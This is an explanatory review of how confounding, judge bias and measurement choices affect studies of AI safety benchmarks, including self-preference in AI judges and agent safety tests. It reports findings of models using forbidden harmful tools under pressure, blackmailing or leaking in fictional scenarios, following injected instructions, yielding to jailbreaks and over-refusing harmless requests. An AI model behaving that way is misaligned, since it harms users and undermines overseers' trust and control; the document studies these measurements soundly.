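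That figure is observational. If GPT-3.5 tends to answer both questions by choosing the better-written summary, its answers will often agree even if recognition has no effect on preference.

So Panickssery and colleagues changed the models' ability to recognise their own writing. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a small set of summary pairs with the right author marked. With 500 articles, both models learned to recognise their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, including on articles from a news source that was not in the training data.

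As controls, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies of the models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to answer at random or always answer "1". These copies showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning itself did not create the correlation.

But judges often choose by position, which could also explain this pattern. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-3.5 reversed its choice 58% of the time and Llama 2 89% of the time. The researchers averaged over both orders, so a judge that always picks the second summary scores 0.5 on both recognition and preference. Any training that weakens this bias could move both scores away from 0.5 together. The controls would then land on the line even if recognition had no effect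 on preference.

In a simpler intervention, Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary with its author's name and then swapped the labels, which left the text and its quality unchanged. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for these two models on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set. The researchers conclude that their experiments support the causal hypothesis but do not fully validate it.

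### The retests

They also acknowledged that they had not checked the judges' preferences against the true quality of the summaries. A judge may prefer its own summaries because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments" that stand in for true quality, and counting only the difference as bias.

Even that leaves a confounder, because a judge that answered a hard question badly may also be bad at grading answers to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was worse than a rival's. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the rival's. The judge no longer had an answer of its own to prefer, so any votes for the worse answer had to come from poor grading.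 They subtracted the rate of these votes from the original rate. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 models on open-ended requests, with size in billions of parameters.

| Size of judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's worse answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
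| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was close to guessing and voted for other models' bad answers as often as for its own, yet it has the highest raw bias score. The raw measure falls with model size while the corrected one mostly rises, so correlating the raw measure with size would give the wrong direction.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, including the one on news summaries, with 16 models and nine datasets. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed zero or negative self-preference. In their introduction, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but they use the same number for something else in their abstract, so the counts are safer to rely on.

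The excess in the larger judges may not come from recognition either. A model that makes a mistake when answering could make the same mistake when grading, and so approve its own wrong answer without recognizing it.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) splits judges' own answers by whether the judge recognised them as its own. On a programming benchmark, self-preference was much stronger for the recognised answers. Other differences between recognised and unrecognised answers could explain this, because the study did not assign recognition at random. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the displayed author and the real author separately, using texts of matched quality. Only the displayed author had a significant effect.

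Telling a judge that a text is its own can therefore change the mark it gives. The evidence that judges recognise their own unlabelled text and mark it differently is weaker, and the original study's measure of self-preference probably included a lot of ordinary grading error. Later work corrected the estimated size of the effect but did less to establish its cause.

### What else the training changes

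Researchers can randomly assign the training meant to change a trait, but not the trait itself, so if the training has side effects, the experiment measures them together with the trait's effect. Some of the models that Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned to answer "1" or "2" began to write summaries made up only of those two characters. A slight change in confidence or caution would be harder to catch.

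Controls account for the side effects common to all fine-tuning, but not those specific to one kind of training. If refusal training also makes a model terser, and customers dislike terse answers, comparing the model with a copy trained on vowel counts won't separate the effect of terseness from that of refusal. An experimenter can measure other traits before and after the change, and can change the same trait in several ways, such as by fine-tuning and written instructions. These methods probably have different side effects, so an effect that appears with all of them is more likely to come from the trait.

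A result from one model may also not hold for another. The recognition study fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, but not GPT-4. An experimenter who studied only the Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters would have concluded that self-preference was an illusion. A deployed model may also have learned its caution through long training on many goals at once, which is hard to imitate with a few hundred examples. Only the developer can copy a closed model freely, so outsiders often have to experiment on smaller, open ones.

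### When there is no experiment

An analyst who has only an adjusted association can still calculate its robustness value, the measure by which Dalal and colleagues' two simulated studies looked equally safe. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett devised it for regression. Suppose that a confounder explains a share *x* of the variance left in the trait after adjustment, and the same share *x* of the variance left in the outcome once the trait is held constant too. Let *R*² be the square of the partial correlation between trait and outcome, and let *f*² = *R*²/(1 − *R*²). The confounder can account for the whole association if

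*x*²/(1 − *x*) = *f*².

Solving for *x* gives the robustness value,

½(√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²).

For a partial correlation of 0.16, *R*² is 0.0256 and *f*² is 0.0263, so the robustness value is ½(0.325 − 0.026), or about 15%.

A confounder that explains 15% of what is left of both variables can remain even after careful adjustment. Adjusting for five covariates, each with a reliability of 0.75, leaves a spurious correlation of 0.16 between two other variables that are equally good proxies for the same factor. The covariates miss 6% of the factor's variance, which makes up 16% of what is left of the trait and 14% of what is left of the outcome, just enough to produce that correlation. The robustness value does not show whether such a confounder exists, and the part of an already measured factor that the covariates miss may be enough.

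In large interaction logs, the robustness value is a useful check on the *p*-value. A partial correlation of 0.01 can be highly statistically significant in a million rows, but its robustness value is 1% regardless of the number of rows.

The E-value, a similar measure for relative risks, is the smallest relative risk that a hidden confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to explain an association away. For a relative risk *R* above 1, it equals *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)), and for one below 1 the analyst first takes the reciprocal. *Association of Vitamin C Supplementation and Genetic Susceptibility with Multiple Sclerosis Risk* reports a hazard ratio of 0.51 and an E-value of 3.33. By the same formula, the Norfolk estimate of 0.63 for women has an E-value of about 2.6. Few single confounders are that strong, but many weak ones together could have produced the association,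 as in Groenwold and colleagues' simulation.

A negative control tests for confounding more directly. The analyst repeats the regression with an outcome that the suspected confounders affect but the trait cannot. If the trait still predicts this outcome after adjustment, some confounding or other bias must remain. Hartwig, Tilling and Davey Smith (2024), in *Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies*, studied whether children in Pelotas, Brazil, who were long for their age at two had higher IQs at 30. Social position was the obvious confounder. They used private school attendance as the control outcome because it depends heavily on social position and hardly on a toddler's length. Before adjustment, children who attended private school had been 0.64 standard deviations longer at two. After adjustment, the gap was 0.09 (confidence interval −0.11 to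 0.30).

This supports the choice of covariates, though the interval includes values almost half as large as the original gap. It also provides little evidence about a confounder, such as a childhood illness, that affects growth and IQ but not schooling.

An evaluator of AI models could use earlier scores as a control outcome, taken from versions saved before the developer trained them to refuse harmful requests. That training cannot change the earlier scores, so if the models that now refuse more also had higher earlier scores after adjustment for a capability composite, something other than refusal must connect the two. But the control outcome has to depend on capability about as much as the real outcome does. With five covariates that again have a reliability of 0.75, and a trait and an outcome that both have loadings of 0.9 on capability, adjustment leaves a spurious correlation of 0.21.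 For a control outcome with a loading of 0.3, it leaves only 0.04, which no model panel could distinguish from zero.

The last option is to compare models from a single developer. These models probably share much of their training data, methods and safety policy, and what they share cannot explain why one refuses more than another. In a larger panel, the analyst can subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and correlate what remains. This removes every confounder that is constant within a developer, measured or not, but not those that vary between its models. If a developer's newer models are both more capable and more cautious, capability confounds the comparison as much as before.

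Measurement error also makes up a larger share of the variation within a developer. If half of the true variation in capability lies between developers, subtracting each developer's average removes that half but none of the error, so a composite with a reliability of 0.89 across the panel has a reliability of 0.80 within developers. The samples are also small. OpenAI contributed six of the 22 models in Wang, Han and colleagues' panel, and with six models and one covariate, a partial correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant.

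Studies of AI judges can get around the shortage of models, because each judge can grade thousands of answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which asks whether judges favour models from their own family, every judge grades the same answers and none grades its own. Averaging over judges shows how good an answer seems in general, and averaging over answers shows how severe a judge is. If a judge still gives its own family's answers unusually high grades after adjustment for both, the general quality of those answers can't explain it. The cause might still be a style that the family learned from shared training data. To test for that, a researcher would have to change the style of the answers while keeping the family the same.

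## How far one factor drives AI benchmark scores

In the cases that Press plots, one hidden variable affects every answer, and any two answers correlate at 0.15 or less. Scores on AI capability benchmarks also seem to share one underlying variable, but they typically correlate at 0.7 or more. Safety benchmarks are less uniform, since some scores rise with capability while others fall, and benchmarks for the same kind of safety often rank models differently.

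### One factor or several

Factor analysis estimates how many latent factors it takes to reproduce the correlations among a set of scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied it to the scores of 156 language models on 10 well-known benchmarks, as reported by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than chance would produce in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

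An earlier study of 591 other models gave a similar result. Ilić and Gignac (2024), cited in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), found that scores on 12 tests correlated with each other at 0.73 on average. They also found a general factor, which correlated at about 0.6 with model size. Zhu's own panel has 96 rows with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and parallel analysis again kept one factor. These scores also come from Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent of Haznitrama and colleagues' result, and some rows are the same model at different reasoning settings.

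Benchmarks that correlate strongly with each other are good proxies for a factor they share. Suppose one factor produces all the correlations, each capability benchmark has a reliability of 0.7, and two safety benchmarks each have a loading of 0.8 on the same factor. The safety benchmarks then correlate at 0.64. By the adjustment formulas, controlling for a composite of two capability benchmarks lowers this correlation to 0.24, and controlling for a composite of twelve lowers it to 0.06. Twelve covariates that each have a reliability of 0.15, the top of Press's range, would leave 0.36. If there is only one factor, evaluators who use many benchmarks can adjust for it much better than Press's survey analyst can.

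Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. *Benchmark correlations*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The page's methods paragraph swaps the last two figures, presumably by mistake.) Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. One of its benchmarks has results for models from 2019 to 2025.

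Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variance in the largest factor (*R*² = 0.505). After Zhu regressed release date out of every benchmark, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to just under 60%. Zhu points out that later models have better data and training methods, so the part of the factor associated with release date includes real progress.

One factor also misses some information that helps predict scores. Zhu left out each of four benchmarks of professional work or tool use in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted them better than one, lowering the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. This advantage appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

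A second factor that adds less than 4% to the variance explained can still matter to an adjusted correlation, which depends on the variance the general factor doesn't explain. If the general factor accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two benchmarks, and a second shared factor accounts for 3.7%, the correlation between the benchmarks after adjusting for the general factor is 0.037/0.20, or about 0.19.

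Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from late 2025, suggests what a second factor might be. The first principal component captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second component was only borderline significant. Models score high on the second if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all Claude models from Anthropic. A factor that depends on a developer's priorities could easily influence safety scores too, and adjusting for a single capability score would not remove that influence.

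Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found many more factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including one for social and ethical judgment. Much of the difference is due to method. They used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than a single benchmark, together with a target of 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is lenient for a small panel. About 18 factors would pass it in a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated, which spreads the effect of a general ability over several of them.

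The eight factors are probably more than noise, because all of them reappeared when the researchers left out 30% of the models. Some are weak, though. The largest loading on the social and ethical factor is 0.38, so that factor accounts for at most about 14% of the variance in any task.

Even if one factor explained all benchmark scores, it might be something other than an ability. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. It also describes a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, the common cause is the developer's money and effort, and a capability composite is a proxy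 for how much of both went into a model.

### Concepts and formats

Benchmarks are usually named after a concept, such as reasoning or bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores reflect these concepts. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by concept. If the concepts are distinct, benchmarks in the same group should rank the models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the middling ones and four with answer-formatting problems, which left 48.

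The capability concepts hardly separated. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with each other, and only summarisation stood apart.

The answers to individual questions supported the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted which questions an AI model would get right, assigning the model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a prediction method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark.

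Safety benchmarks agreed with each other less than capability benchmarks did, even when they shared a label. Within refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Modelling separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label, compared with 0.012 for capability benchmarks. A concept like bias may have several dimensions, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. But an association between "refusal" and some outcome might hold for one refusal benchmark and disappear with another.

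Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise a model for declining harmless requests. A single tendency to decline requests would produce this pattern. That tendency would be a separate hidden factor, which a capability composite would not measure.

Other safety benchmarks seem to measure capability. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the passage often gives too little information to answer the question. If Maria and John both go to the gym, and the question is which of them is strong, the right answer is that it can't be determined. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers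 report for a new commercial model.

Benchmarks scored in the same format also tended to have higher correlations. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues regressed the correlation between each pair on whether the two measured the same concept and whether they used the same scoring format: multiple choice, free text matched to a fixed answer, or free text graded by an AI judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they combined the two formats that didn't use an AI judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

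That last result may exaggerate the role of format. If AI judges grade most of the refusal benchmarks and few of the others, a regression can hardly separate the effect of format from that of the concept being tested. Individual cases are more convincing. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks, not with the refusal benchmarks that AI judges grade. Likewise, one benchmark's results for racial bias agreed more with its own results for gender bias than with another benchmark's results for racial bias.

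Shared formats are one source of the correlated errors that limit what adjustment can remove. MMLU and GPQA are both multiple-choice tests, so a composite of the two counts skill at multiple choice as capability. The composite also doesn't measure how well a model writes in a style that AI judges score highly. If an AI judge grades both the trait and the outcome, and the effect of style on its grades accounts for a quarter of the variance in each, that alone makes the two correlate at 0.25. Adjusting for capability would not lower this correlation, even if capability were measured perfectly.

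Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before they compared concepts, so it may hide finer distinctions between capabilities. They suggest that future researchers first regress this factor out of every benchmark. Their findings held both for the 27 models released before October 2024 and for the 26 released later.

### Safety scores and the capability score

The capability score in *Safetywashing* comes from 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues standardised the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and reasoning. Each model's score was its value on the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance. The table gives the rank correlations of some safety benchmarks with this score, with scales reversed where necessary so that a higher score always means safer.

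| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| TAP | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −0.43 |
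| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, and the researchers treated correlations below 0.40 as low. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. They concluded that a developer could present a bigger model as a safer one, which they call safetywashing. They want anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and designers to look for safety properties that do not automatically improve as models become more capable.

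Ren and colleagues worry about positive correlations with capability, because those let capability pass for safety. Negative correlations can mislead just as much when capability is a hidden common cause. Multiplying each test's correlation with capability in the table shows that capability alone would make ETHICS and the sycophancy test correlate at about 0.82 × −0.67 = −0.55. An analyst who didn't account for capability might conclude that moral knowledge makes models flatter their users.

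In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to design a safety test whose results would not depend on capability. They gave 12 models simulated tools in 5,874 scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, or AI systems that copy themselves. They told the models that a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one would both complete the task. The safe tool then returned an error every time, while messages put the model under growing pressure to finish. OpenAI's o3 used the harmful tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%.

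The researchers describe capability as largely decoupled from safety on this test, because a model's safety correlated at only about 0.10 with its Arena rating. (The caption of their plot gives the same figure for harmful behaviour, which would reverse the sign.) But with only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with no relation or a fairly strong one in either direction. Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of capability, since they correlated at only 0.62 with the capability score in *Safetywashing*.

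The differences between developers were much clearer. The three Google models used the harmful tool in 75% of scenarios on average, compared with 26% for the four OpenAI models.

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, also report a correlation of 0.10, here between the size of 26 small open models (124 million to 4 billion parameters) and their average safety score. An AI judge scored each answer 1 if it was safe, 0 if it was harmful and 0.5 if it was ambiguous. Small models often wrote text too garbled or irrelevant to count as safe or harmful. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the judge rated 55% of the answers from 16 of the models ambiguous. Across the benchmarks, less fluent and coherent answers were ambiguous more often.

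Capability therefore affects these scores even though the correlation is low. A model that responds to every harmful request with gibberish scores 0.5. A more capable model that refuses half of the requests and fully complies with the other half also scores 0.5, although it is far more dangerous. When Shaik and colleagues counted ambiguous answers as safe or as harmful instead of halfway between, the models' ranking changed substantially on three of the benchmarks.

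### Whether to adjust for capability

Suppose a safety score correlates at 0.36 with an outcome, such as how rarely a model causes accidents for its users, and both correlate at 0.6 with capability. The partial correlation between the score and the outcome, controlling for capability, is zero, because 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0. At least three different situations would produce these numbers.

Capability may be a common cause of higher safety test scores and fewer accidents, with the score itself having no effect on accidents. In that case, adjusting for capability gives the right answer.

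Capability may instead be a step between the trait and the outcome. If the safety score measures a habit of checking one's own work, the habit could make a model more capable, which could prevent accidents. Strengthening the habit by one standard deviation would then improve the outcome by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 standard deviations, but adjusting for capability would hide this whole effect.

Capability may be part of what people mean by safety. A model that can identify which command will delete a database causes fewer accidents, and many people would count that ability as safety. Suppose the safety score is 0.6 times capability plus 0.8 times willingness to avoid harm, and capability and willingness are unrelated. If accidents depend only on capability, adjusting the safety score for capability removes the part of safety that prevents them and leaves only willingness, which doesn't affect accidents.

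| Role of capability | Raw correlation | After adjustment | Effect of improving safety by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 0.36 | 0 | None |
| Step between trait and outcome | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Part of safety | 0.36 | 0 | 0.6 for the capability part, none for willingness |

Adjusting for a step between cause and effect, which epidemiologists call overadjustment, can hide an effect or create an association between unrelated variables. Suppose that refusal training has no effect on success at customer service but raises capability scores by teaching models to follow instructions. Models from well-funded developers also have higher capability scores and, for separate reasons, do better at customer service. Among models with equal capability scores, those with more refusal training will tend to come from poorer developers, and so will do worse at customer service.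 If each of these links has a strength of 0.6 and funding is unrelated to refusal training, the raw correlation between refusal training and success is zero, but the partial correlation is −0.29.

Ren and colleagues want to separate safety from capability because they think safety research should achieve something that bigger models would not bring anyway. They accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but such systems can also do more harm when misused. Still, they are wary of metrics that control for capability after the fact. Researchers who had studied whether image models cope with corrupted pictures proposed such metrics, but later work gradually moved away from them.

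"Safetywashing" recommends benchmarks that exclude capability by design. The Brier score, which grades how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, correlated at 0.955 with accuracy across chat models. The score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. The calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. Dropping the second term serves the same purpose as regression adjustment but doesn't require a proxy for capability. This works only when the designer can identify which part of a score is capability, and few safety benchmarks have a formula that can be split this way.

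Critics of *Safetywashing* object that more capable models are also newer, and that developers have probably put more safety work into newer models. The correlations may then reflect how AI has developed so far and be little evidence about the benchmarks themselves. For example, if developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their newest models, the negative correlation for WMDP could become positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by including more models with special safety training in the sample.

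In reply, a member of the research team agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and do not establish a causal or intrinsic connection. The team sees them as a practical way to start looking for safety problems that will persist as models grow, and thinks the method makes the most sense for comparing models trained with the same techniques.

Zhu's figures give a rough idea of how large this problem could be. An *R*² of 0.505 means that the general factor correlates with release date at 0.71. If safety work makes a safety score correlate with release date at 0.7, the score will correlate with capability at about 0.5, even if neither affects the other. If a trait and an outcome each correlate with release date at 0.7 and are otherwise unrelated, adjusting for capability would only reduce their correlation from 0.49 to 0.32.

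Release dates are public, so an analyst can add them as a covariate. But they are a poor proxy for safety work, which differs between developers. In Sehwag and colleagues' results, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, used the harmful tool in 46.1% of scenarios, while o3 and o4-mini, from April 2025, used it in 10.5% and 15.8%. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the later Gemini 2.5 Pro both had high rates, which were almost equal.

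### Data that would settle the matter

To separate the effects of format and concept, researchers would need to test each concept in every format. For example, the same harmful requests could appear as multiple-choice questions and as open-ended prompts, with both AI judges and people grading the open-ended answers. Desai and colleagues had to use existing benchmarks, which do not cover every combination.

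Epoch AI suggests a test for whether general capability is deep or contingent. If it is deep, scores should follow it even on an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared models for. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

Researchers can test how much a safety score depends on knowing the rules by asking models about a rule and then checking whether they follow it. When Sehwag and colleagues did both, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, but they used it in 47% of scenarios on average. Ignorance of the rule therefore can't explain why some models broke it much more often than others. Recognising harm during a task may still matter, because average use rose to 64% when the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names, even though the instructions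 still forbade the tools and described the consequences.

A developer could run a training experiment to find out whether capability is a common cause of the trait and the outcome or a step between them. The developer would take base models of several sizes from one family, give some copies of each the usual safety training and others a stronger version, and measure the outcome in every copy. If safety scores rise with size under identical safety training, capability influences them. If stronger safety training changes the capability scores of models of the same size, capability is at least partly an effect of the trait, and adjusting for it would hide or distort some of the training's effect.

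## Adjusted associations between safety behaviour and other outcomes

Few developers run training experiments of that kind, so evaluators mostly rely on panels of models. Wang and colleagues used a panel of up to 22 models from nine developers to check whether scores on four safety benchmarks for agents (AI systems that act through software tools) were associated with three outside outcomes after adjusting for measured capability. One adjusted correlation was 0.72, large enough that it is worth testing whether a hidden factor explains it.

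### Four benchmarks and three outcomes

R-Judge tests whether a model can tell which of 571 records of agents at work are unsafe. The other benchmarks test the model as an agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests how it responds to requests to carry out 44 harmful tasks. AgentDojo covered only five models, too few to analyse.

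The first outcome is success at 40 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer. The second is how rarely a model blackmails someone or leaks information in fictional scenarios. The third is a jailbreak test, which measures whether a model still refuses forbidden requests when they are worded to get round its safety training. The table gives rank correlations for 19 to 21 models, with scores reversed where necessary so that higher means better or safer.

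| | Customer service | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability composite, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, adjusted for capability | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted for capability | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted for capability | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Capability, measured by a composite of MMLU and GPQA, predicts success at customer service, and no safety score detectably improves that prediction. This is only weak evidence that the safety scores are irrelevant to customer service. The 95% interval for AgentHarm runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so models less willing to do harm could be much worse at it.

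The R-Judge row uses specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels as safe. The benchmark's official score is F1, which combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are right, but a model that answered "unsafe" every time would get an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models evaluated. The choice of score also affects the adjusted results. Across 18 models, the partial correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaks is +0.41 with specificity but −0.46 with recall, the share of unsafe records caught. Neither correlation is significant, but an evaluator who chose the score after seeing the results could have reported either sign.

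### Whether capability explains the 0.72

Suppose that MMLU and GPQA each measure capability with an illustrative reliability of 0.75. If AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both had loadings of 0.6 on capability, adjusting for the two benchmarks would leave a spurious correlation of 0.07. Both loadings would have to be about 0.97 to leave a spurious correlation of 0.72. The composite's correlation with the jailbreak outcome would then be about 0.90, but it is 0.08.

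At face value, a correlation of 0.08 means that the jailbreak outcome has a loading of less than 0.09 on capability. Even if AgentHarm had a loading of 0.9, the spurious part would be only 0.02. With only 21 models, the true correlation might be as high as 0.5, but that would raise the spurious part only to about 0.15. When Wang and colleagues later expanded the panel to 41 models, capability correlated with the jailbreak outcome at 0.34, which would allow a spurious part of about 0.09.

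Capability is a more serious concern when the outcome depends on it. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge, the average of specificity and recall, has a partial correlation of +0.19 with customer-service success. If both measures correlate with the capability composite at 0.6, and the composite consists of two benchmarks that each have a reliability of 0.75, adjusting for it would leave a spurious partial correlation of 0.09, about half of the reported figure.

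If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary linear one, the robustness value for the partial correlation of 0.72 is about 63%, so only a very strong hidden confounder could account for all of it. But the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and at 0.17 the robustness value is only 16%.

An ability that MMLU and GPQA don't measure, such as using tools, might still explain the association. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favours weak agents. Among the 18 models common to three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B has the highest AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score.

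*SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, shows how large this effect can be. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a harm rate of 79.6%, compared with 72.4% for the older DeepSeek-V3. The older model failed to find a workable approach in 26.1% of runs, and the newer one in 13.8%. If none of those failed runs were also counted as harmful, the older model caused harm in 98% of the runs where it found an approach, and the newer one in 92%. The newer model's higher overall harm rate would then be mainly due to its finding a workable approach more often.

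If the jailbreak grader also treated useless answers as safe, incompetence could raise both of Wang and colleagues' scores. A second AI judge, from a different developer, recorded how often each model refused the AgentHarm tasks. This refusal rate gives a model no credit for trying a task and failing. When it replaced the AgentHarm score, the partial correlation was still 0.67, so incompetence probably explains little of the correlation.

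### Harmful compliance and developer practice

A simpler explanation is that AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues call the result convergent evidence, meaning that two tests of the same thing agree. The hidden common cause would then be willingness to comply rather than capability. A developer can use one test to predict the other, but a model with a good AgentHarm score isn't necessarily safe in other ways. The adjusted correlation between AgentHarm scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

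The tests also share a scoring method, because OpenAI models grade both. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on every combination of prompts and scorers from five safety benchmarks. Changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts. In Wang and colleagues' data, though, a Google model's grades for the jailbreak answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the OpenAI grades, so a quirk of the OpenAI graders is unlikely to explain the 0.72.

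It also doesn't seem to come from models that refuse everything. AgentHarm scores had a partial correlation of −0.01 with the tendency to refuse harmless requests, although a sample of 17 models can't rule out a moderate relation.

The evidence for differences between developers is stronger. In the expanded panel, seven developers had at least three models each. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variance in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% of the variance in resisting jailbreaks. These effect sizes allow for the number of developers. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores, but they scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 respectively on avoiding blackmail and leaks.

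Developer practice, such as how much safety training a company gives its models, may therefore be a second hidden factor. Wang and colleagues published AgentHarm scores for 18 models but did not report an effect size. Mistral's three models score between 0.24 and 0.35, Amazon's two score 0.75 and 0.76, and Meta's three range from 0.39 to 0.89. In a similar calculation on these scores, the developer accounts for about 0.36 of the variance.

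If the same developers did better on both tests, this factor alone would produce a correlation of about √(0.36 × 0.57) = 0.45. This estimate is rough because the two shares come from different sets of models and only one is adjusted for capability. It suggests that developer practice could account for much of the 0.72 correlation, but models from the same developer also differ in ways that affect their scores on both tests.

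*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) provides some evidence against a developer factor. Nakao and Takemoto gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Their regression gave each model family its own baseline, which would capture a difference between developers. Among models with publicly available weights, almost no variation between families remained after adjustment for size and release date.

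The median rate of medical ethics violations was 23.7% for closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 72.8% for the open models. The developer factor may mostly reflect this difference between closed and open models. Adjusting for release date could also hide the effect of safety work that many developers adopted at about the same time.

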